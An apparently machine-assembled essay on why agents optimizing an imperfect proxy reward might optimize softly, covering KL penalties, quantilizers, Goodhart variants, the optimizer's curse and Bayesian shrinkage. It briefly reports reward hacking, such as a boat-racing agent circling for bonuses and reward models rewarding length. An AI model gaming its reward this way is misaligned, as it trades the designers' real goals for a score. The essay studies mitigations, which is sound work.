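# Why optimize a proxy softly? Decision-theoretic justifications for regularized optimization under proxy-reward uncertainty

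## Proxies, soft optimization and what a justification must show

Soft optimization is a family of rules for choosing among options when the only available score is imperfect. An ordinary optimizer takes the highest-scoring option. A soft optimizer deliberately holds back by staying near a trusted pattern of behaviour, ending its search early, or settling for an option that scores well enough. Some writers call this "mild optimization". Engineers who train language models routinely use one such rule, although Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that few people understood the motive for it. Whether the practice is rational is a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. It seems that an agent that doubts its score could correct the score for that doubt and then fully maximize the corrected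 score.

The proxy U is the score that the agent can compute and optimize. The true value V is what the agent's designers care about. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes V as U plus an "implicit reward", the part of the designers' intent that U omits. The base distribution π0 is a distribution over actions that the designers trust, usually because it describes how people or earlier systems already behave.

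A comment under the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* works through the case of a school that pays its teachers by their students' test scores. Here U is the test score, V is what the students learn, and π0 is how the teachers taught before their pay depended on scores. Good teachers' students score higher and learn more than bad teachers' students. But any teacher can also teach to the test, which raises scores and reduces learning.

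The standard AI case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers show people pairs of texts, train a reward model to predict which text a person will prefer, and adjust a language model so that its outputs get a high predicted reward. Here π0 is the language model before the adjustment, U is the reward model's output, and V is whatever people want from the text. U is rough from the start. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

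### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four effects that now go by his name. The *regressional* effect occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score, so the class with the best results was probably also lucky. In the *extremal* effect, very high scores may occur only in circumstances unlike those in which score and goal went together, such as a school that teaches nothing but practice papers. In the *causal* effect, an intervention can raise the score without furthering the goal, as when a school drills its students in exam technique. The *adversarial* effect occurs when another agent with its own goals exploits the measure, as when a teacher alters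 grades to get a bonus.

The four effects are not equally hard for a maximizer to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional effect as the easiest, because Bayesian reasoning can discount a high score for its likely error. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the proxy and the true goal changes sharply outside the observed range. Typical outputs avoid this effect, which is an informal argument for staying near π0. For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal effect with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high reward then yields longer answers that are no better.

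Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains in U come with losses in V. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy. As they optimized the proxy further, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly following a parabola. Carey collects starker cases, including a boat-racing agent that circled endlessly to hit one bonus item and never finished the race. But an imperfect proxy need not fail like this. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), earlier formal work found that the outcome depends on how often the true value and the gap between U and V take extreme values, known as the tails of their distributions.

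### Maximization, the KL penalty and the quantilizer

A policy, π, assigns a probability to each action. *Maximization* puts all the probability on the action with the highest U (or spreads it over the actions tied for highest).

The *KL-penalized objective* subtracts a charge for leaving the base distribution:

J(π) = E_π[U] − τ·KL(π‖π0)

E_π[U] is the expected proxy score under π. The KL divergence, KL(π‖π0), is the sum over actions of π(a)·log(π(a)/π0(a)), with natural logarithms throughout. It is the average, under π, of the log-ratio of π's probabilities to the base ones. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and infinite if π uses an action to which π0 gives no probability. A larger penalty strength τ means softer optimization. The objective originated in optimal control, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also notes that at zero penalty the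 objective no longer depends on the base model.

The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed, samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution π0, ranked by the proxy U. For a finite list of actions, Carey's definition adds up base probabilities from the highest U down until the total reaches q. Each action counted in full gets its base probability divided by q, the action at the boundary gets whatever probability remains, and the rest get none. No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π0, and the rule's worst-case guarantees depend on that cap. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. Its example of what to avoid is a system that makes money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash.

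### The Gibbs policy and its value

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. Let Z be the expected value of exp(U/τ) under the base distribution, and define the Gibbs policy as

π*(a) = π0(a)·exp(U(a)/τ) / Z

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof that this policy is the best one. Take logarithms in the definition of π* and rearrange, which gives U(a) = τ·log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + τ·log Z for every action. Substitute this for U in the objective. The base probabilities cancel, and what remains is

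J(π) = τ·log Z − τ·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is −τ times a KL divergence, so it is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π = π*. The Gibbs policy π* is therefore the unique maximizer, and the maximum value is τ·log E[exp(U/τ)], with the expectation under π0. Any other policy falls short of this maximum by τ times its KL divergence from π*.

This is the Gibbs variational formula, also called the Donsker–Varadhan variational principle (*Information from coincidences*, 2026). *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (Singh, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) traces the finite case to an exercise in a 1959 book by Solomon Kullback and the general case to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) uses the same formula to prove guarantees about learning from data, in a setting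 without agents or rewards. This generality is a reason for caution, because the formula shows which policy solves the penalized problem but not why anyone should want to solve it.

### Four actions

Suppose an agent has four actions, A, B, C and D, with base probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 5. D is the suspicious action because it scores far above the others and almost nobody takes it.

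At τ = 1 the four weights π0·exp(U) are 0.600, 0.815, 0.665 and 1.484. They add up to Z = 3.565, and dividing by Z gives the Gibbs policy, about (0.17, 0.23, 0.19, 0.42). Its expected proxy is 2.68 and its KL divergence is 1.41, so the objective is 1.27, which equals log Z. Always choosing D would give a proxy of 5 and a penalty of log 100, or 4.61, so the objective would be 0.39, less than the 0.53 from keeping the base distribution.

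| Rule | A | B | C | D | Expected proxy | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Gibbs, τ = 2 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| Gibbs, τ = 1 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 2.68 | 1.41 |
| Gibbs, τ = 0.5 | <0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 4.88 | 4.34 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 4.61 |

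A modest change in τ moves the agent from near-imitation to near-maximization, so an argument for the KL penalty that doesn't specify τ leaves most of the agent's behaviour undetermined. Whether the quantilizer or the Gibbs policy at τ = 1 is more cautious depends on how one measures departure from π0. The quantilizer has a larger KL divergence, as well as a lower expected proxy, but the Gibbs policy multiplies the probability of D by about 42 relative to π0, while the quantilizer multiplies no probability by more than 10.

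### Why some single action is always best

Under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the utility is V and the agent's beliefs are held fixed, each action a has an expected true value v(a), which already averages over all the agent's doubts about the proxy. The expected value of a policy π is the sum of π(a)·v(a) over all actions. This sum is linear in the policy and is a weighted average of the v(a), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Some single action is therefore always optimal, and randomizing can only match it, by choosing among actions that tie for the highest v(a).

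In the four-action example, suppose the agent trusts the scores of A, B and C but thinks D is worth 5 with probability p and −20 otherwise. Then v(D) = 25p − 20, so the agent should choose D every time if p is above 0.88 and C every time if p is below 0.88. Doubt about D changes which action is best, but it never makes a mixture better than the best single action.

At p = 0.8, the expected value of V is 0 for D, 0.60 for the Gibbs policy at τ = 1, 1.80 for the quantilizer, and 2 for C. Both soft rules beat the agent that maximizes U, but both lose to the agent that maximizes expected V, so beating the proxy maximizer isn't enough to justify a soft rule. Choosing C is already soft with respect to U, and ordinary expected utility maximization selects it. A justification for softness must also explain why an agent should stop short of the best v(a).

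The result also holds for decisions that unfold over time. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state–action pair, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives action probabilities in each state. Its occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with a visit at time t counting γ^t. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses two facts about these measures. A policy's expected return is linear in its occupancy measure, because it is the sum of the measure's entries, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners all come from deterministic policies. A linear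 function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal. If the rewards are uncertain, the same argument applies with each reward replaced by its mean. If the agent learns about V as it acts, the argument applies once the state includes what the agent has observed.

The KL-penalized objective can favor a randomized policy because its penalty is not linear in π. The penalty has one part that discourages actions that are rare under π0 and another that rewards entropy, that is, spreading probability out. Only the entropy term produces randomness. Without it, the agent maximizes the expected value of U + τ·log π0, which is linear in π, so it always picks D at τ = 1 and A at τ = 2. *when to use quantilization* likewise observes that agents that maximize a mixture of proxy and imitation tend to settle on one fixed action. The entropy term is not part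 of the expected value of V, so including it requires a separate argument.

### Premises that can break the result

Every argument below for stopping short of the best expected value relies on at least one of four premises.

The linearity result takes the agent's beliefs as given, but they may be wrong. Suppose the agent puts p at 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.5. It computes v(D) = 3.75 and chooses D, whose expected value is really −7.5. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have had an expected value of 1.05, but an agent that knew the right odds would have chosen C and got 2. So wrong beliefs justify soft optimization only for designers who distrust the agent's beliefs, cannot correct them, and have better grounds for trusting π0.

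*A criterion other than expected value.* A cautious designer may ignore how likely each of the two possibilities for D is and minimize the largest possible expected shortfall from the best action in hindsight. Always choosing C risks a shortfall of 3 and always choosing D risks 22. Choosing D with probability 12% and C otherwise limits the expected shortfall to 2.64, so randomizing is strictly better by this criterion. Anyone who uses this justification must explain why an agent that has probabilities should ignore them.

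A criterion can also be nonlinear for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the proxy. Korbak and colleagues argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that produces only the best text. On their view, the spread of outputs matters in itself, and the KL penalty preserves it. That may well be a good reason to use the penalty, but it would apply equally if U and V were identical.

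*The effort of deciding.* Finding the best action can take effort. An agent that samples from π0 until it draws D needs 100 draws on average, and if each draw takes effort, settling for C or B can be better overall. This effort depends on how the agent chooses, so it need not be linear in the policy. Like the wish for variety, it would remain even if the proxy were perfect.

Soft optimization can be justified by assuming an opponent who knows the agent's policy, but not which action the agent will draw from it, and who chooses where the proxy is wrong. If the agent's choice is predictable, the opponent will place the error there. Spreading probability across actions limits the damage, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The opponent may be real, such as a person gaming the measure, or hypothetical, representing the errors the designer most fears. Optimizing with a KL penalty is exactly equivalent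 to defending against a hypothetical opponent who is penalized for distorting the reward.

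## The optimizer's curse and Bayesian shrinkage

The simplest reason to distrust a high score is that the highest of several estimates is probably too high, even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. This holds without mistaken beliefs or a hypothetical opponent. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The curse is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it shows how far ordinary Bayesian reasoning can go towards soft optimization.

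### Why the highest estimate is too high

Let V_i be the true value of option i and U_i its estimate. The estimate is unbiased if its error, U_i − V_i, averages zero whatever the true values are. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate and believes that estimate expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. Smith and Winkler call this gap the expected disappointment.

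The gap grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints their figures: 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With thirty options the gap is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. An agent that searches more widely will therefore see a higher top score even when there is nothing better to find.

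The gap shrinks when the options really differ. Suppose the three true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, with the same errors as before. The 2006 article understated the disappointment in this case, giving 0.22 at Δ = 1 where the right figure is 0.54. The cause was an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put right after a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed it out. The corrected values are:

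| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A short proof in Ben-Haim's notes establishes that the average disappointment is never negative. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

U_i* − V_i* ≥ U_i* − V_j ≥ U_j − V_j

The first inequality holds because V_j is at least as large as V_i*, and the second because U_i* is at least as large as U_j. The truly best option does not depend on the estimates, so the right-hand side averages to zero. The left-hand side, which is the disappointment, must therefore average at least zero.

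The proof does not require independent errors, but correlation affects the size of the gap. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If that amount is 1 and the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher of the two overstates the truth by 0.5 on average. If the errors always agree, they can't raise one estimate above the other, and the average overstatement is zero.

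An agent that overestimates an option will be disappointed by it, but may still have been right to choose it. With three worthless options, the agent loses nothing by taking the top one, since the others are no better. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes the same distinction between a wrong forecast and a bad choice. The curse would justify softer optimization only if it changed which option the agent should pick.

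### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior belief. Suppose that, before seeing any estimates, the agent believes that true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². Each estimate adds an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior density of V, given an estimate u, is a constant plus

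−(v − m)²/(2s²) − (u − v)²/(2σ²)

This is a quadratic in v, so the posterior is also normal and its mean lies at the peak. At the peak the derivative is zero, which gives (u − v)/σ² = (v − m)/s². Solving for v gives the posterior mean:

E[V | U = u] = m + w·(u − m), where w = s²/(s² + σ²)

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it moves the estimate towards the prior mean. The weight w is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between options. As the errors grow, w falls from near 1, where the estimate barely changes, to near 0, where the agent mostly keeps its prior.

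Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the disappointment because a posterior mean is an option's expected value given the estimates, and the agent chooses using those estimates. Whichever option the agent picks on that basis, its expected value is its posterior mean. Unbiasedness doesn't guarantee this, because it only means that an estimate is right on average given the true values, which the agent never sees. For the three worthless options, an agent that knew true values never vary would set s² to zero. All three estimates would then shrink to zero, which is the value the agent would get.

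One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the adjusted values are also estimates, so they are subject to the same curse. They aren't if the prior and error variances are correct, because the posterior mean already accounts for the chance that the top score was lucky. The objection does hold if the agent has guessed those quantities wrongly, but how much softness that would justify is a separate question.

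### Equal noise keeps the ranking, unequal noise can change it

When every option has the same prior and the same error variance, every estimate gets the same weight w. Shrinkage then multiplies each estimate's distance from m by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The agent lowers its expectations but still picks the same option.

titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulates this with a charity evaluator that ranks 30 programs by lives saved per million dollars. True effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives and errors one of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the estimate for the top program was typically about 50 lives too high. Here w is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200, and after this correction the evaluator was as likely to underestimate the winner as to overestimate it. It still funded the same program.

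So in this setting the curse alone, however large, is no reason to choose a different action. In the four-action example, suppose the proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 5 are estimates with error variance 1, and the prior on true values has mean 0 and variance 1. Each posterior mean is then half the proxy score, and D still has the highest, at 2.5.

When estimates are unequally noisy, shrinkage can change which option ranks highest. Suppose, with the same prior, one option has an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25, and another has an estimate of 4 with error variance 4. The first estimate has a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and shrinks to 1.6. The second has a weight of 1/5 = 0.2 and shrinks to 0.8. The agent should therefore take the first option, even though its original estimate is lower.

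In a second simulation, titotal made half of the 30 programs "speculative", with the same spread of true effects as the "grounded" ones but errors four times as large. An evaluator that relied on the raw estimates chose a speculative program 93% of the time, even though one of the grounded programs was usually better. Ignoring the speculative programs and funding the top grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives as relying on the raw estimates. Shrinkage did even better by multiplying grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2. A speculative program then needed a raw estimate four times as high to rank equally with a grounded one, and the evaluator chose a grounded program 90% of the time.

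The weight depends on the ratio of σ to s, so this is not a general rule against uncertain options. If one class of programs has errors twice as large as another's and true effects twice as spread out, it deserves the same weight. The prior mean also matters. In titotal's example, buying yourself an Xbox is almost certain to save no lives, and that certainty does not make it a better option.

Estimating s and σ is the hard part, because an evaluator sees only estimates of the effects and rarely learns their true values. If the errors are correlated, a correction that ignores this will also be too strong. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the curse and relies largely on close scrutiny of its top candidates. But it does apply shrinkage by judgement to deworming programs, multiplying their estimated benefit by 0.13 because most of the evidence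 comes from follow-ups to a single experiment.

The base distribution also matters when it affects how noisy each proxy score is. Suppose the four scores are averages from 100 past trials, with actions taken at the frequencies in π0, and each trial has an error variance of 3. Then A has 60 trials, B has 30, C has 9 and D has one. The error variance of C's score is 3/9, so its weight is 0.75 and its posterior mean is 1.5. D's error variance is 3, so its weight is 0.25 and its score of 5 shrinks to 1.25. The agent should choose C. D ranks below C because it is rare under π0, which in this example means that the agent has little evidence about it.

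### When the errors have heavy tails

If errors are normal, or follow any other distribution whose log-density is concave, a higher score always implies a higher expected true value than a lower score from an equally noisy source. This can fail if very large errors are too common.

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, model the proxy as U = V + X, where the error X is independent of the true value V. They treat optimization as conditioning, in which the agent draws options at random and keeps only those with U above a threshold t. They ask how the expected true value of the surviving options changes as t grows.

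The answer depends on how quickly the probability of extreme values falls off. Under a normal distribution, it falls very fast. Among draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. A very high sum of two normal variables is therefore most likely to come from a fairly high value of each, because an extreme value of either is so improbable. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, exceeding a slightly higher threshold is almost as likely as exceeding a high one, so a very high sum usually comes from one enormous term and one ordinary term. If the enormous term is usually the error, the agent's search has mostly selected for large errors.

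Thomas and Kwa state two conditions under which this happens completely:

- The error X is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When two independent copies of X have a very large sum, almost always just one of them is large.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor. More exactly, P(X > t) divided by P(V > t) must grow faster than t to some power greater than 1.

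If both hold, the expected value of V given U ≥ t typically rises at first, but as t grows it returns to its unconditional mean, which is what the agent would get on average by choosing at random. If instead the right tail of X is lighter than an exponential and V has no upper limit, expected V grows without bound. When X and V both have heavy tails, the result depends on which tail is heavier.

The four-action example shows the reversal if V again has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, but every score has an error from a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. The expected true value is then about 0.45 for a score of 1, 0.72 for a score of 2, 0.44 for a score of 5 and only 0.2 for a score of 10. For large scores u, it is roughly 2/u. A true value of 5 would be five standard deviations above the prior mean, while a Cauchy error of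 that size is unremarkable, so the agent should attribute most of a score of 5 to error.

| Assumed error in the scores | A | B | C | D | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 for every action | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | D |
| Normal, variance 3 divided by the number of trials | 0 | 0.91 | 1.50 | 1.25 | C |
| Cauchy, the same for every action | 0 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.44 | C |

In the Cauchy case, the agent makes a different choice even though all four scores are equally noisy. It still maximizes expected true value, which is now highest at a moderate score.

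Thomas and Kwa call the bad case "catastrophic", which overstates it. Selection achieves nothing in that case, but it does no harm because the error is independent of V. For any fixed value x of the error, selecting for U ≥ t means selecting for V ≥ t − x, which can't lower the average of V. Since this is true for every x, selection can't leave the agent worse off on average than a random draw.

Without independence, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the proxy is unbiased at every true value. Suppose V is as likely to be negative as positive, with exponential tails on both sides. Let options with positive V have no error, and let an option with negative V = v have an error of plus or minus (v² − v), each with probability one half. The errors cancel on average, but half of the options with V = −10 score 100. An option with positive V scores 100 only if its true value is 100, which is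 vastly rarer. So nearly every option that scores 100 or more has a true value of −10 or less, and raising the threshold lowers the average true value of the options above it without limit.

Thomas and Kwa concede that independence will fail in practice. Complicated plans are likely to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate, so the sizes of V and X should rise together. Dependence can also help, since a formal proof may be both an excellent answer and easy to check. One commenter doubts that independent noise captures the main worry, since an expert may judge honest proposals well but fall for a manipulative one. This failure is an example of the extremal effect, and the tail analysis is best read as a study of the regressional effect alone.

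 Adding a KL penalty does not remove the problem of heavy-tailed error, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show.

### Shrinkage in large-scale experiments

Online companies face the curse whenever they run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to an old or a new version of a product. A company launches the changes that tested well, so its estimates for launched changes are too high on average. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested corrections for this bias at Meta. Their method uses *empirical Bayes*, which estimates the prior from past data, here the results of earlier experiments.

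They compared three ways of estimating a change's effect. The first uses the measured result unadjusted. "Global shrinkage" applies the normal–normal formula with a prior mean of zero and one prior variance s² for all experiments. "Hybrid shrinkage" replaces s² with (u² + s²)/4, where u is the experiment's own result, so results further from zero get wider priors. If s² and σ² are both 1, global shrinkage turns results of 2 and 10 into 1 and 5, and hybrid shrinkage turns them into 1.11 and 9.62.

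The data came from 167 experiments across several business units. Each experiment had about 940 experimental units, which could be single users or advertisers or clusters of them. Meta later repeated each experiment on a new sample, and the researchers used the repeat as a stand-in for the truth. The mean absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the uncorrected estimates, 1.121 with global shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 with hybrid shrinkage (21% lower). Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the repeats, which no correction could remove.

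Hybrid shrinkage did better because some changes had unusually large true effects, and global shrinkage pulled their estimates down too far. Hybrid shrinkage assumes heavy-tailed true effects and normal errors, the reverse of the damaging case in Thomas and Kwa's analysis. If the true value V is normal and the error is Cauchy, the expected V given a score of 5 is 0.44. If the distributions are swapped, it is 4.56. An agent that knows only that its proxy is noisy therefore cannot tell whether to believe an extreme score.

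Mudd and colleagues also identify a case in which shrinkage alone is not enough. If a company tests one change repeatedly and uses only the tests that passed, it must also adjust the posterior for selection, because the failed tests were evidence too. An agent that scored one plan repeatedly and kept the best score would need the same adjustment. The posterior needs no further adjustment when a company tests many different changes and launches the winners.

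This is good evidence that shrinkage improves estimates when, as in an A/B test, random assignment makes the errors close to unbiased and the company can calculate their variance. The errors of a learned reward model are not guaranteed to have either property. The study also measured only the accuracy of the estimates, and did not test whether shrinkage would have led Meta to launch better changes.

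### What the curse justifies

The posterior means in all these examples are the expected true values v(a) from the linearity result, so some single action is always best. The argument supports discounting each score according to its reliability, re-ranking the actions, and taking the top one. It gives no reason to randomize or to choose an action with a lower corrected score.

The shrinkage argument also does not support a fixed attachment to the base distribution. Suppose the record in the four-action example doubles to 200 trials, so that C has 18 and D has two, and the average scores stay the same. C's posterior mean rises to 1.71 and D's to 2.00, so the agent should switch to D. With enough trials, it should believe the proxy. But if the scores do not change, a KL penalty with a constant τ holds the agent exactly as close to π0 after a million trials as after a hundred.

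## Whether modelling all the uncertainty makes softness unnecessary

Shrinkage corrects a score for noise. Some writers think that an agent could treat every doubt about its proxy the same way and would then not need soft optimization. Their argument has four premises. First, the designers' goals amount to a true value function V, even if nobody can write it down. Second, the agent has a probability distribution over the possible versions of V that reflects all the available evidence. Third, it can calculate every action's expected V under that distribution. Fourth, expected value is the right criterion for choosing actions. If all four hold, the agent should take the action with the highest expected V. *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, reaches this conclusion for an agent with what the team calls ideal beliefs.

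### No disappointment under the agent's own beliefs

The reason that shrinkage removes disappointment carries over to every other kind of doubt. Let x be everything the agent has observed, v_x(a) the expected value of V(a) given x, and a* the action for which v_x(a) is highest. Once x is fixed, so is a*, and therefore

E[V(a*) | x] = v_x(a*)

Averaging both sides over x gives E[V(a*) − v_x(a*)] = 0. The agent expects no disappointment, however many actions it searched.

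Every expectation in this proof uses the agent's own distribution, so the result holds for any prior, however inaccurate. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion (2019) illustrates this with an agent that has nine coins and wants the one most likely to land heads. Eight are fair, and the ninth lands heads 70% of the time. The agent knows the ninth coin's bias, but for each of the others it considers every bias equally likely. It flips each coin twice. A fair coin that lands heads both times gets a posterior mean of 3/4, which is higher than 0.7, and there is a 90% chance that this happens to at least one of the eight. The agent therefore finds the best coin only 10% of the time, slightly less often than if it had picked at random. It would have chosen correctly every time if it had ignored the flips.

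Another participant answered that the agent should have used a better prior. That is true, but the agent doesn't know that the coins are fair, and nothing in its calculations shows that its prior is wrong. The proof therefore supports maximization only to the extent that the agent's beliefs are reliable.

### Mixtures of imperfect proxies

*Embedded Agency*, which Abram Demski co-wrote, claimed that Bayesian reasoning can handle regressional error. Demski partly withdrew that claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who had defended the Bayesian approach.

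Demski starts from the intuition that if hard optimization breaks each of several imperfect proxies, it will probably break their weighted average too, since the average is also an imperfect proxy. The average may be closer to V and so withstand more pressure, but that is only a difference of degree. Maximizing the average also gives the agent only a weak reason to hedge. In the comments, Demski imagines an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. If an object that works as both is less efficient to make, the agent will fill the universe with one product and ignore the other hypothesis.

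Armstrong argues that all-or-nothing behaviour is not always a mistake. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), a robot is rewarded for each turn it spends in one of two squares, left or right, but it does not know which. If it thinks "left" is 50.1% likely, it goes left and stays there. Before anyone knew which hypothesis would be judged more likely, a supporter of either would have preferred this policy to alternating, because alternating wastes turns moving between the squares. Armstrong thinks the result feels wrong because people know that their values have diminishing returns, which this reward leaves out. If each further turn in a square is worth even slightly less than the last, the best policy visits both squares infinitely often.

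So the designers can fix a bad mixture by putting more of what they know into it. This is a good answer to the paperclip case, but it works only for knowledge they can express.

### Beliefs that leave out the truth

Bayesian guarantees usually assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. The prior in the nine-coin example met this condition, since "every bias equally likely" includes fairness, and with enough flips the agent would have learned which coin was best. But suppose a coin is fair and the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25% of the time or that it does so 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 flips, heads and tails typically differ by about eight, so the agent gives odds of thousands to one in favour of a false hypothesis. However many more flips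 it sees, its confidence keeps swinging from one hypothesis to the other.

Demski expects real agents to be in this position, because an agent is a small part of the world and can't hold a complete model of it. People also may not have an exact utility function for the agent to find. Armstrong granted that the argument needs realizability, and proposed to secure it by defining "what people want" as whatever a specified procedure constructs from evidence about them. The right answer is then among the procedure's possible outputs. Demski was not persuaded, partly because the set of hypotheses might have to be impractically large. Another commenter suggested the weaker requirement that any plan ruled out by the true preferences also be ruled out by at least one of the agent's hypotheses.

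In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong concedes that no weighting can make up for a missing variable. If an AI's objective includes only world GDP and human survival, no function of the two will account for human happiness.

### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if its predictions match what happens on average, so that nobody could improve them with a rule such as "subtract a tenth from every estimate above 0.9". The agent with two hypotheses about a fair coin never becomes calibrated. It keeps predicting heads with a probability near 25% or 75%, although the coin lands heads half the time. Updating on the flips never corrects this error, because neither hypothesis is that the coin is fair.

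Demski argues that calibration does more than Bayesian updating to counter the regressional effect. Suppose that options with estimates above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would notice this and lower those estimates, and might then favour options with estimates of about 0.989. This correction applies to the agent's final estimates and is hard to express as a hypothesis about the world.

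Demski adds that even a correction that preserves the final ranking can matter, because estimates also affect earlier decisions, such as how much to give up to keep a class of options available. But calibration comes from a track record, and the agent has little or none for extreme options it has rarely or never met, so the extremal effect remains.

### Outvoting the true value function

Even if the true value function is among the hypotheses, the agent may choose a plan that scores badly on it because the plan scores well on the others. By Demski's first estimate, the true hypothesis is guaranteed some influence only if its weight is above one half. Suppose every hypothesis scores plans from 0 to 1, and the true one has weight w. A plan that scores 0 on the true hypothesis and 1 on all the others has an expected score of 1 − w. A plan with the opposite scores has an expected score of w,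 so the agent prefers the first plan whenever w is below one half.

Armstrong replies that this assumes equal stakes. If the true hypothesis implies a steep loss when some key feature disappears, a small weight on that hypothesis is enough to protect the feature. The four-action example shows both points. Suppose C is worth 2 on both hypotheses, while D is worth 5 on one and less than 2 on the other. If D's lower value is −1, choosing D over C either gains 3 or loses 3, so the pessimistic hypothesis must have a weight above 50% to rule out D. If the lower value is −20, a weight above 12% is enough, and if it is −200, about 1.5% is enough.

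*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) gives Armstrong's larger example. People care about five known variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 for raising variables, with diminishing returns. If its objective is the average of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If the objective is the expected average of all 105 that matter, it spends something on every variable, but very little on a few "stiff" ones that need more of the budget to raise. Armstrong then makes the objective the expected *minimum* of the 105, so neglecting any one of them ruins the outcome. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that at least one matters is about 99%, and the agent raises all 1,005 to the same level. It is still an ordinary expected utility maximizer, and it behaves cautiously because the fragility of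 value is built into its objective.

This shows that maximization can produce caution without any soft rule. But the protection depends on the scale of each hypothesis, so a false hypothesis with enormous stakes would dominate the average in the same way. *When Goodharting is optimal* therefore recommends rescaling the hypotheses to make them comparable. Rescaling removes some of the protection that steep losses gave. If the bad value is −20 and the agent rescales each of the two hypotheses about D to run from 0 to 1, the pessimistic hypothesis needs a weight of 37.5% to prevent D, up from 12%.

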